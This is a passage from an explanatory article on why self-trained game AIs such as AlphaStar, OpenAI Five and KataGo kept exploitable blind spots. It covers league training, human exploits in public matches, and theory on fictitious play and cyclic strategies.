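DeepMind made AlphaStar use a camera view on the ladder and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. TLO, who advised on the restrictions and co-wrote the Nature paper, thought its control was excellent but no longer superhuman. Liu (2021) disagrees in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, after building a small reproduction of the program and studying 90 of its ladder replays. In the Protoss agent's games, AlphaStar made 182 effective actions per minute and its opponents made 154. Without camera movements, Liu puts the figures at about 124 and 78. AlphaStar could also select its own units outside the camera's view, and it never misclicked.

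But extra speed did not make the agents better at beating each other. When Vinyals and colleagues retrained AlphaStar with half the permitted number of actions, its Elo rating fell only from 1,540 to 1,536. Retraining it with double the limit lowered the rating to 1,411, possibly because the agents spent their training refining battle control instead of learning more strategies. Humans might suffer more from a fast opponent than other agents do, so these results don't show how much the remaining advantages helped on the ladder.

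### Training against exploiters

DeepMind trained the ladder version in what it calls the league, a population of agents that play against each other and against saved copies of their past selves. DeepMind's October 2019 post, *AlphaStar*, explains the problem the league was meant to solve. An agent in ordinary self-play may learn to beat its current self while forgetting how to beat an older one. In rock-paper-scissors, it could keep switching from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever. Training against a varied population should help break such cycles.

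All the agents started from networks that had learned to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games, and training penalised them for straying too far from human play. There were twelve, in three roles:

- The three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games as self-play and 50% against saved players of all kinds. The other 15% were against old main agents that they could no longer beat and against saved main exploiters.
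- The three main exploiters tried only to beat the main agents. Once an exploiter beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy of it. The exploiter then went back to the imitation network and started again, which encouraged it to find a different weakness.
- The six league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat every saved player in the league. After each saved copy, they had a 25% chance of starting again.

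A main exploiter resembles the adversary that beat KataGo, but that adversary played against a fixed version of KataGo, while AlphaStar's main agents kept learning from the exploiters' attacks.

The league also had to decide which saved players each agent should practise against. Choosing them all equally often would waste many games on opponents that the agent already beats every time. If A is the agent and B a saved player, the league instead picked B with probability

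P(B) = f(A's win rate against B) / sum over all candidates C of f(A's win rate against C)

Main agents and league exploiters normally used f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the opponents they lose to most, and a larger p makes the preference stronger. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about their own strength, because an agent learns little from losing every game. Suppose an agent has four possible opponents and p is 2:

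| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Chosen equally | Hardest first, (1 − x)² | Closest match, x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 71% | 32% |

The hardest-first rule pushes an agent to improve its worst results instead of its average. The full league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. If each were equally likely to be chosen as an opponent, an exploit that only one of them used would come up in about 0.1% of games, so the agent could keep a good average without learning to counter it.

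### Did the exploiters help?

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in smaller experiments limited to Protoss against Protoss on one map. They began with main agents alone and compared ways of choosing opponents. Besides Elo, they measured each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Win rate against the most troublesome past version |
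|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half hardest first | 1,540 | 71% |

An agent trained by pure self-play came within 21 Elo points of one trained by the best method, but on average it lost more than half its games against the earlier version of itself that beat it most often.

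Adding main exploiters to the mixed method raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The team also compared whole leagues by letting each choose its best mixture of agents to play against another league's. This measure reflects how exploitable a league is, and the score rose from 6% with main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds of exploiter.

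This is good evidence that exploiters make agents more robust to the sort of strategies a league produces, but it doesn't test them against a determined outsider. The opponents used for the Elo ratings were agents trained to follow 17 chosen strategies and relatively early players from a full league. In the main 44-day run, the main exploiters became less successful over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign of growing robustness. But each exploiter could train for only a limited time before it had to start again. The cyclic adversary in Go looked like a failure for a long time before its win rate jumped, so a time limit might have ended that run too early.

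The league's results also show that StarCraft II allows many rock-paper-scissors patterns. The team counted only cycles in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games, and found about three million that involved an exploiter but only around 200 among main agents alone. The newer main agents usually beat the older ones and the exploiters, while the specialised strategies beat one another in cycles.

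### Results on the ladder

In the summer of 2019 AlphaStar played on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, against Europeans who had agreed that they might meet it. They did not know which opponent it was. The final agents played 90 games and won 61:

| AlphaStar's race | Rating (MMR) | Share of ranked players below it | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 of 30 |
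| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 of 30 |

Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races and placed above 99.8% of ranked players. About 90,000 people on the European server were active enough to have a rank. The Grandmaster league holds the top 200 players in each region.

The secrecy kept the test fair, but it also protected AlphaStar from people who might have prepared for it. The secrecy was imperfect. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that during an earlier round, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind stopped that round and spread the final games over more accounts. AlphaStar's ladder rating, like KataGo's rating, measures average-case strength, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test conditions do not directly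 measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if people played it repeatedly.

### What opponents and replays revealed

By August people were sharing dozens of replays of games against suspected AlphaStar accounts. Korzekwa saw the program trap itself in its base with its own buildings, crowd its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one well-placed enemy, and stick with plans that were clearly failing. Skilled humans almost never make these mistakes, and Korzekwa thought they resembled the one MaNa had exploited.

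Liu describes several such failures in the games DeepMind released. In one, a Zerg player defended with Lurkers, which attack from underground and can't be attacked until a detector reveals them. AlphaStar's army advanced, took damage and retreated several times over a few minutes. AlphaStar could have built a detector at any time during this but never did. It's fairly basic knowledge that players need a detector against invisible enemies, so this failure fits the definition of a blind spot well.

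Another opponent used a variation of the cannon rush, an early attack in which a Protoss player secretly builds gun towers beside the enemy base. AlphaStar had learned to send workers to destroy the towers before they were finished. This player built two supporting buildings in a narrow space with a tower between them. AlphaStar's workers split up among the targets and failed to stop the tower, and AlphaStar lost the game.

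AlphaStar also had trouble with obstacles. Its Zerglings ran back and forth outside a base whose entrance the opponent had blocked with buildings. In another game, it kept ordering a Dark Templar, which can fight only at close range, to attack a tower completely surrounded by workers. The Dark Templar would have had to kill a worker first to reach the tower.

Liu blames AlphaStar's inability to reason from the rules and its lack of search through possible futures. Search alone wouldn't fully fix this, since KataGo searches thousands of positions and still loses rings of stones. A shortage of suitable training games is at least as plausible an explanation, especially for the cannon rush, since AlphaStar could handle the usual version. Liu also found AlphaStar's strategies repetitive. About 93% of the Zerg agent's games followed the same plan of expanding early and then attacking with Ravagers,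 a type of artillery, although the league was supposed to encourage variety. A human who knew this could have prepared for it.

These examples come from individual games, many of them losses, so we can't infer from them how often exploiting each mistake would work. No one reported repeating the same trick against the final ladder agents, as Pelrine did against KataGo. But MaNa said in October, in a statement DeepMind published, that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses. Dave Churchill, a computer scientist who runs a StarCraft competition for AI programs, told Scientific American that AlphaStar remained vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

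### Against the best players

AlphaStar was never shown to surpass the best humans. The version that beat TLO and MaNa had a full view of the map and faster bursts of combat actions than people seem to manage, and the fairer version was not rated at the very top. To check their method, Vinyals and colleagues calculated TLO's ladder rating from his last 200 games and got 6,334. Their formula for predicting results from ratings would give him about a 54% chance of beating the Protoss agent and an 81% chance of beating the Zerg agent. AlphaStar's ratings came from only 30 games per race, so they are uncertain enough that the Protoss agent might have been slightly stronger than TLO, but TLO was not the best player in the world. Churchill called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program to date, though not close to a world champion.

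The public could play AlphaStar openly at Blizzard's BlizzCon convention in California on 1 and 2 November 2019. Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (2019) called it nearly impossible to beat, and *Take That, Humans!* described people standing in line to "get walloped". Neither gives individual scores. Even with scores, informal convention games would be weak evidence about the best professionals, and they would not show whether a player could find a weakness after weeks of looking. DeepMind considered its StarCraft challenge complete.

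Other groups developed successors to AlphaStar. SCC, which built on its methods, beat professional players in June 2020. However, Liu infers from SCC's videos that it played without a camera, and estimates that it made many more effective actions per minute than AlphaStar had on the ladder. Liu rates another successor, the open-source TStarBot-X, as weaker than SCC. Beating professionals shows that an agent is strong, but learning how exploitable it is would require freezing it and training an attacker against it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

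## How did human players beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bots?

The most successful way to beat OpenAI Five, OpenAI's five-player Dota 2 system, was to avoid fighting it. In April 2019, one team won ten games in a row by slipping past its heroes and destroying its buildings, during a public event in which OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its games. Unlike the people who met AlphaStar on the ladder, everyone at this event knew what they were playing, and many were looking for weaknesses to exploit. In 2017, players had found several odd ways to beat OpenAI's earlier one-against-one bot.

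### The one-against-one bot

Some Dota 2 tournaments include a short one-on-one form of the game, which a player wins by killing the opponent's character twice or destroying a defensive tower. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), its bot won 26 of 27 games in this format against six strong players, most of them professionals, over five days in August 2017. Artour "Arteezy" Babaev, one of the highest-rated players in the world, lost all ten of his games.

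The bot's one loss was to a professional known as Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand unusually early. A wand gains charges when enemies cast spells nearby, and its owner can use them to heal. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight it seemed likely to win, then healed. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand because it trained against copies of itself that chose from a fixed list of a few dozen item combinations.

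OpenAI added Pajkatt's combination to the list and kept training. Three days later another top player, Sumail, noticed that the bot was casting spells from where its opponent couldn't see it. Spells cast this way don't add charges to the opponent's wand, a rule OpenAI's developers hadn't known. Sumail lost 6-0 to that day's bot and called it unbeatable, though he won two of three games against the previous day's version.

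OpenAI then set up the bot at The International, Dota 2's main annual tournament, and invited people to beat it by any means they could. They played more than 1,000 games and found three methods that worked:

- Players led away the bot's creeps, the computer-controlled troops that march towards the enemy base in waves. A player ran behind the bot's tower just as a wave appeared, got the creeps to give chase, and did the same with later waves. Eventually dozens of creeps were following the player around the map, and the bot's tower was slowly worn down.
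- Players bought two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, which made them much faster than the bot at the start. This gave them a quick first kill, and they then needed only one more.
- Several players killed the bot at the very start by landing three to five spells in quick succession. This took a lot of skill. They had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, far above the average player but well below Arteezy's 10,000.

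The creep trick looks most like a blind spot, since it depends on the bot failing to respond to something slow and obvious. Some tricks failed, including an attempt to distract the bot with couriers, the units that carry items to heroes. OpenAI doesn't say how many times humans won, so it is unclear how reliable any of the methods was. It also doesn't name the people who discovered each one.

OpenAI thought it could fix all three much as it had fixed the wand problem, but it moved on to the five-player game instead. It expected that adding each new trick to the training would not be enough in that game, because the system would constantly face situations that were not in its training.

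### The losses of August 2018

OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International in August 2018, to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and to a group of Chinese stars. These were not its only losses that month. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a list of its important matches, some of them private:

| Date | Opponents | Length of games won (minutes) | Length of games lost (minutes) |
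|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 22, 25 | 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 17 | 39, 49 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming; Chinese stars | none | 46, 52 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 32, 48, 49 | none |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 24, 25, 26, 28 | none |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 17, 28, 32 | none |
| April 2019 | OG | 21, 38 | none |

In August 2018, OpenAI Five won only short games. It tended to force large group fights early on and could win in under 20 minutes if these went well, but it had no way to recover if it fell behind. At The International, it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game, according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), and paiN Gaming then beat it with a series of strategic attacks.

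Many observers suspected that the bots planned too little for the late game. The writer gwern argued in *OpenAI Five Benchmark*, a forum discussion from that month, that the bots' training method should make very long-range planning hard to learn, and that people might win by surviving the first rush and gaining an advantage later.

The training method favours the near future by discounting later rewards. A reward t seconds away counts for roughly e^(−t/H) of its full value, where H is called the horizon. A reward ten minutes away counts for about 4% of its value with a three-minute horizon and 49% with a 14-minute one. OpenAI raised the horizon from one minute to 14 over the course of training. In a separate test, it continued training an agent that had been trained with a three-minute horizon, using longer ones, and the agent won more games with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes.

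Rule changes also affected these games. Until six days before The International, OpenAI Five had trained with five invulnerable couriers. They brought a constant supply of healing items, which let its heroes keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. At The International, each team had a single courier that could be killed. A third party also chose the heroes, whereas OpenAI Five had usually picked its own.

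OpenAI didn't blame the courier change for the losses, and the private games support this, since Team Secret won twice under the old courier rule with OpenAI Five choosing its own heroes. The loss on 5 August is easier to excuse. The audience had deliberately given OpenAI Five a bad set of heroes (OpenAI, 2018), which any team would struggle with.

The winners at The International were among the best players in the world and may simply have played better, so none of this shows a blind spot in the sense used for Go. OpenAI's developers had suspected that their system was not yet as good as the top humans, and in the last few days before the event they hurriedly changed its training settings, hoping for a sudden improvement.

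### More training and the win over OG

OpenAI kept the same basic method and trained for longer. By April 2019 it had used eight times as much computation as in August, and the new version won 99.9% of its games against the old one. OpenAI (2019) notes that this figure is inflated because the games used an update of Dota 2 that the old version had never trained on.

OpenAI Five's late game seems to have improved quickly. In October it won two games of more than 48 minutes against Team Lithium, and it won all twelve of its listed games after The International. Insufficient training therefore explains the 2018 losses better than a fixed limit on how far ahead the method can plan.

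On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2-0. *OpenAI Finals* (Irpan, 2019) cites a ranking that placed OG eleventh by then. OG tried to exploit the bots' weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. Johan "N0tail" Sundstein told The Register (2019) that he had been sure of winning the first game, and that OG needed to split the bots up. OG lost that game in 38 minutes and the second in 21.

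### Opening the system to everyone

Two games against one team could not show whether OpenAI Five had exploitable weaknesses, so OpenAI let anyone play it online in an event called the Arena. The event ran from the evening of 18 April to the end of 21 April, and 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%.

The wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes right after both sides chose their heroes. Most of these teams probably quit because they expected to lose, though a few had technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* pairs the 4,075 wins with the 99.4% rate, which includes abandoned games.

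The first human win came after 459 games. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* credits it to Alpha Red, a professional Thai team, and mentions that some people accused the human side of cheating.

Twenty-nine teams won at least once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games and that three others won three in a row. These numbers don't quite fit OpenAI's totals. If 29 teams won 42 games, only 13 of the wins were repeats, but the four teams Engadget describes would have had 15 repeat wins between them. The sources may have counted teams differently when players changed sides. Both report the ten-win team, which had nearly a quarter of all the human wins.

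### Ten wins in a row

According to ONE Esports, this team won by spreading out along the three paths, or lanes, that connect the two bases and attacking buildings while avoiding group fights. The players also killed OpenAI Five's creeps before they could reach the team's base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so OpenAI Five's heroes could not simply walk into the base and win.

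The team used invisibility to escape ambushes and attack buildings without being caught. It also bought items that do extra damage to buildings. A side loses the game when its Ancient, a building, is destroyed. Once OpenAI Five's Ancient was exposed, the team destroyed it quickly, and OpenAI Five did too little to defend it.

At least the team that used this exploit could repeat it. A team that wins 74% of its games has only a 5% chance of winning any given ten in a row, so this team's true win rate with the strategy was probably higher than 74%. That estimate is somewhat generous, because people noticed the streak only after it had happened, and the team may have lost other games while working out its approach. But luck can't plausibly explain the streak when nearly everyone else was losing 99% of the time.

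The bots' failure to defend the Ancient also looks like a blind spot, since protecting it is one of the first things a beginner learns. MaNa beat AlphaStar similarly, by raiding its base instead of fighting its army.

However, there is no evidence that weak players could do the same. GamesBeat reported that the 115 people who beat OpenAI Five had an average rating of 6,500, when about 5,000 was enough to be in the top 5% of players. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. His statement is compatible with the ten wins if the strategy takes a lot of skill to carry out.

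OpenAI Five's trouble with invisibility may have come partly from its hand-written rules. Players usually reveal invisible enemies with consumable items. A script controlled when OpenAI Five bought consumables, and it stopped the purchases after a certain point in the game. Brockman said that more training could not fix the scripted parts, but that the system could still learn to deal with invisibility.

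The bots also lacked some information about the game. In a question-and-answer thread that OpenAI team member nadipity started during the Arena, a commenter pointed out that the bots could not see where an enemy had cast Shrapnel, a spell that damages everyone in an area. They walked in, took damage and walked out again. They also did not notice the wall created by another spell, Fissure, until it blocked their way. One of the developers agreed that the team had missed some observations. More training games would not fully solve this problem, because the network never receives the information.

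### Preparing for unfamiliar opponents

OpenAI tried to prepare OpenAI Five for varied play. The system played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions, so that it would not forget how to beat older strategies. It had no equivalent of the exploiters in AlphaStar's league.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the rule for choosing past versions. Each one has a score q, and the chance of choosing it is proportional to e^q. When the current agent beats past version i, the score of that version changes:

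new q = old q − 0.01 / (N × p)

N is the number of past versions and p is the chance of choosing version i. If the current agent loses, the score stays the same. Dividing by p corrects for some versions being chosen less often than others. On average, each version's score therefore falls in proportion to how often the current agent beats it.

Suppose there are 100 past versions, and the current agent always beats one of them but beats another only half the time. After 10,000 games against past versions, the first version's score will have fallen by about 1 and the second's by about 0.5. If the scores started equal, training now picks the second version about 1.6 times as often as the first. The rule concentrates practice on opponents that still beat the agent, but it can choose only from past versions of OpenAI Five. If none of them split up and avoided fights as the ten-win team did, the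 rule gives the agent no practice against that strategy.

OpenAI also randomised the conditions of the training games. It varied the heroes on each team and their starting strength, gold and speed. It sometimes weakened Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, so that the agents could learn that killing it was worthwhile. It also added, removed and swapped the items that heroes bought, using records of what people usually buy. This generalised the 2017 fix, because the system would meet many unusual items in training without first having to lose to opponents who used them. But both sides still played in OpenAI Five's own style, whatever they had bought.

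The Arena used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and banned items that let a player control several units at once. Seventeen heroes allow 6,188 possible teams of five, compared with more than 167 million from the full set. OpenAI Five therefore didn't have to face most of the abilities and combinations that opponents could have used to surprise it. OpenAI had tried training with up to 25 heroes, but the bots' play with the added heroes reached only about the level of the top 5% of players before the OG match. In a small experiment, using 80 heroes slowed early training by only about 20%, so a larger pool may have been feasible. But training speed is little evidence of how many weaknesses the full game would have exposed.

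Finally, OpenAI Five did not learn during the Arena. Every team played the same frozen copy, so a strategy that worked once was likely to work again. WIN.gg notes that teams repeated their most successful approaches for this reason. Simply adding the games to the training data would probably not have helped much. One developer explained in nadipity's thread that the system's millions of games against itself would have far outnumbered them.

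### What a 0.6% loss rate means

The Arena result is strong evidence that an ordinary team, and even most very good teams, would lose to OpenAI Five under these rules. It also makes a very simple exploit unlikely, since players shared ideas on Reddit and Discord and some played for many hours.

The overall win rate is a much weaker guide to the worst case. Without the ten-win team's streak, it would have been 99.6% instead of 99.4%. A strategy that probably works most of the time therefore changed the average by less than a fifth of a percentage point, because only one team used it so successfully. If a hundred teams had learned it on the first day, the average could have been very different with no change to OpenAI Five.

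The teams also had only a short time to search for weaknesses. They played an average of 2.3 games each over just over three days, whereas the adversary that learned to beat KataGo played about a million games.

After the Arena, OpenAI trained a new system called Rerun from scratch, using about a fifth as much computation as OpenAI Five. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, which gives a firmer figure for the worst case. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, OpenAI Five averages −0.96 or worse against Rerun, so its exploitability is at least 0.96 out of a possible 1.

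This doesn't mean that OpenAI Five had a blind spot as severe as KataGo's. Rerun learned by playing against itself and past versions, and was probably just a better player overall. OpenAI shut OpenAI Five down on 22 April 2019, the day after the Arena closed, so outsiders couldn't train an attacker against it or test whether weaker teams could copy the ten-win strategy.

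## Why does training by self-play leave gaps?

There are two main explanations. A program may cycle through strategies, learning to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat older ones. It may also learn very little about positions that never come up in its own games, because both sides play the same way and make the same mistakes. The evidence from Go favours the second explanation. Mathematicians have proved that one idealised form of self-play leads to unexploitable play, but no Go program trains that way.

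### Why self-play looked safe

If a program can find a weakness in its own play, it can use that weakness against itself and learn from the loss. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, describes this process in the Communications of the ACM interview *Playing With, and Against, Computers*. AlphaGo had what he calls delusions, persistent errors in judging certain positions. His team collected 100 of these positions, and AlphaZero eventually judged them all correctly without any special training. When the team started again from new random weights, training corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order. Silver concluded that "we really need to trust" the process.

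But the team already knew about these errors. Wang and colleagues also expected self-play to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, and the ring attack was hard to find.

### Fictitious play

The theoretical case for self-play rests on fictitious play, a method that Brown published in 1951. Two players play the same game repeatedly, and in each round both choose the best response to how often the opponent has used each option so far. Robinson proved in the same year that in two-player zero-sum games the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In such games, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

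The averaging is essential because players who respond only to each other's latest choice can cycle forever without becoming any harder to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, if two such players both start with rock, both then choose paper, then scissors, then rock again, even though each choice beats the one before it.

Fictitious play also keeps switching, but more and more slowly. In this example, both players start with rock and stay with their current option when another looks equally good:

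| Rounds | Both players choose | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 2–4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 |
| 5–10 | Scissors | 1, 3, 6 | 0.30 |
| 11–19 | Rock | 10, 3, 6 | 0.21 |
| 20–31 | Paper | 10, 15, 6 | 0.16 |

After four rounds, each player has chosen rock once and paper three times. Scissors would win three times out of four against that mixture and lose once, for an average score of 0.5, so both players switch to scissors.

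The player's current choice keeps changing, and only the average of its choices over time becomes safe. To benefit from this, the player would have to pick one of its past choices at random each time. KataGo users normally run a single recent network instead of picking at random from past ones.

Fictitious play can also be very slow. In this example, exploitability takes about 6,700 rounds to fall to 0.01 and about 670,000 to fall to 0.001. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that it would always fall at least this fast, in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds. Yuanhao Wang (2025) disproved this in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* with a game that has ten options per player. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that for every whole number k ≥ 2, there is a game in which exploitability falls only in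 proportion to 1/t^(1/k). For k = 8, their game has 76 options per player, and cutting exploitability to a tenth takes about 100 million times as many rounds.

These games were designed to be slow, so Go might not be as slow. But the general guarantee gets weaker as the number of strategies grows, and even tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies, where each strategy is a complete plan for the game (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020, *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*).

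KataGo's training differs from fictitious play in two important ways. KataGo plays against its current self rather than a mixture of all its past versions, although its training data include games from a range of recent networks. Each new network is also just whatever improvement training produced, not the exact best response that fictitious play requires.

### Transitive and cyclic parts

Whether beating the previous version is real progress depends on the game. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that the results of any such game are the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Write φ(v, w) for agent v's average result against agent w, which is positive if v usually wins. In a purely transitive game, each agent has a rating f, and only the difference in ratings matters:

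φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a purely cyclic game, each agent's results average zero over all opponents, so its wins balance its losses. A real game can be split into a part explained by the agents' ratings and a cyclic part that is left over, where each agent's rating is its average result.

Suppose KataGo always beats a novice, the novice always beats the cyclic adversary, and the adversary wins 97% of its games against KataGo. Counting a tie against oneself, the average results are 0.02 for KataGo, 0 for the novice and −0.02 for the adversary. The split is then:

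| Pairing | Average result for the first player | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo against novice | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Novice against adversary | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Adversary against KataGo | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.98 |

The results among these three players are almost entirely cyclic, but the cyclic share depends on which players are included. If we added a thousand ordinary players who lose to KataGo and beat the adversary, KataGo's rating would rise to nearly 1 and the adversary's would fall to nearly −1. The ratings would then predict almost all games well, but not those between KataGo and the adversary.

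In a transitive game, an agent that beats its previous version also beats all the earlier ones. In a game with a large cyclic part, each new version can beat the last without any overall improvement. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that an agent that seems simply inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Before 2022, a novice seemed simply inferior to KataGo, because nobody had seen a player that completes the cycle by beating KataGo and losing to the novice.

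### Do cycles shrink as players improve?

Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that cycles, in which styles of play beat one another in a circle, become rarer near perfect play. They compare games that people enjoy to a spinning top, with skill as its height and the amount of cycling as its width. The top is wide in the middle. It narrows towards perfect play because fewer styles remain competitive, and towards the bottom because players there lose to nearly everyone. If KataGo were close to perfect play, self-play should have had few cycles left to deal with.

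The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their proof, the players use early moves as a code to identify themselves, then play on to a prearranged result. No one trying to win would play like this, so we can learn little from the cycle about matches between serious players.

To test the shape, they built about 1,000 agents per game by varying how deeply a program searched and which random numbers it used, and they included agents that tried to lose. The cycles were largest among agents of medium strength, but the Go test used only a 3×3 board. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found a similar pattern in human games from two online chess servers, and *JiangJun* (2023) found one in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

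The Go result contradicts the simplest version of the hypothesis. In that version, strategies form layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles can exist only within a layer. KataGo, the adversary and the novice form a cycle, so all three would have to share a layer. Under the hypothesis, the top layers should be narrow, but this one would include both a novice and a program stronger than any professional.

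The hypothesis could still hold if KataGo is far from perfect play. It may be, since its exploitability was at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. But the hypothesis would then offer little reassurance about other strong programs, because KataGo's ordinary results gave no sign of this.

Czarnecki and colleagues also have a looser version, because real games don't divide into neat layers. They find the equilibrium mixture of all the strategies in a sample, put the strategies it uses into the top cluster, remove them, and repeat with the rest. Each cluster as a whole does at least as well as the ones below it, but a strategy can still lose to one from a lower cluster. In a sample of KataGo, the adversary and the novice, the equilibrium uses each about a third of the time, so all three belong to the top cluster. Adding a slightly stronger program that also defends its rings would push all three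 into the second cluster. So the shape depends on which strategies the sample includes, and no one can sample Go thoroughly.

A more convincing defence is that the hypothesis describes players who are trying to play well in general. The adversary was trained to beat one opponent, and neither the sampled agents nor the human records contain many strategies like that. Czarnecki and colleagues foresaw this problem, noting that training can produce very weak strategies that still beat their chosen opponents. They also mention the exploits that people found against OpenAI Five, and argue that cycles may be a bigger problem for learning algorithms than for humans. Cycles could therefore be rare in ordinary games between strong players, but someone who searches for them could still find them.

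### Positions that self-play never reaches

The cycle between KataGo, the adversary and the novice shows that KataGo has a weakness, but not why training failed to remove it. In Go, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, the best move doesn't depend on the opponent's habits. A program that kept revisiting every position could therefore work backwards from finished games and correct all its errors, even if it only ever played itself. But Go has far too many positions for this, so what a program learns depends on which ones its games reach.

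A small example shows how a huge error can survive. White can make an ordinary move, which leads to an even game, or a strange one. After the strange move, Black wins by defending. If Black plays elsewhere instead, White can win by attacking, but loses by also playing elsewhere. The same program plays both sides, and it badly underestimates the attack:

| Position | Program's estimate of White's chances | White's chances with best play |
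|---|---|---|
| After the ordinary move | 50% | 50% |
| After the strange move | 2% | 0% |
| Strange move, then Black defends | 3% | 0% |
| Strange move, then Black plays elsewhere | 2% | 100% |
| Strange move, Black elsewhere, then White attacks | 1% | 100% |

White chooses the ordinary move, which is correct, so the 98-point error further down the tree doesn't affect the program's results in self-play. An outside opponent who knows about the error can play the strange move, wait for Black to play elsewhere, and win.

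Random exploration doesn't necessarily help. Suppose it occasionally makes White play the strange move. Black plays elsewhere, White sees no point in attacking and also plays elsewhere, and Black wins. Training then treats the result as evidence that Black didn't need to defend. The program corrects its mistake only if White also tries the attack. Suppose the strange move comes up in one game in 1,000 and the attack needs four moves, each with a 1% chance of being played. The full attack would then occur once in 100 billion games, while KataGo had played somewhat more than 50 million by 2022. The real odds are better because search can find a capture a few moves away. However, it often misses one that takes longer.

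Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, explain that AlphaZero explores little of what can happen later in a game because its training games all start from the opening position and it picks moves at random only near the start. They changed the training to start many games from an archive of positions that had come up in earlier games or searches. In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, the modified program learned faster and did better against reference opponents and standard AlphaZero. But they didn't train an attacker against it, so the results don't show whether its worst-case performance improved.

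KataGo already starts some self-play games after several randomly chosen moves, or from slightly altered positions from its past games, according to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026). This varies the training positions, but only around those that its own play produces. Slightly altering an ordinary position is still unlikely to produce a large ring of stones under attack.

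A related theorem in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) shows that a fixed collection of games between two equilibrium players is not enough to learn an equilibrium strategy reliably. The collection must cover each side's equilibrium strategy against every strategy the opponent might use. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) describes this requirement as a cross. In a table with one player's strategies as rows and the other's as columns, the data must cover the whole row and the whole column that meet at the equilibrium. The paper also shows that less coverage can be enough in some games.

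Self-play mostly fills in the diagonal of that table, where both players use the same strategy. The theorem explains why even a huge number of games between strong, similar players may not teach a program to handle an unusual opponent. It does not apply directly, though, because a program in self-play keeps producing new games and can change which kinds it collects.

### Teams of five

The guarantee for fictitious play covers two-player zero-sum games, which include Go and one-on-one StarCraft II. A Dota 2 match has two sides, but if the ten characters choose their actions separately, it is a ten-player game.

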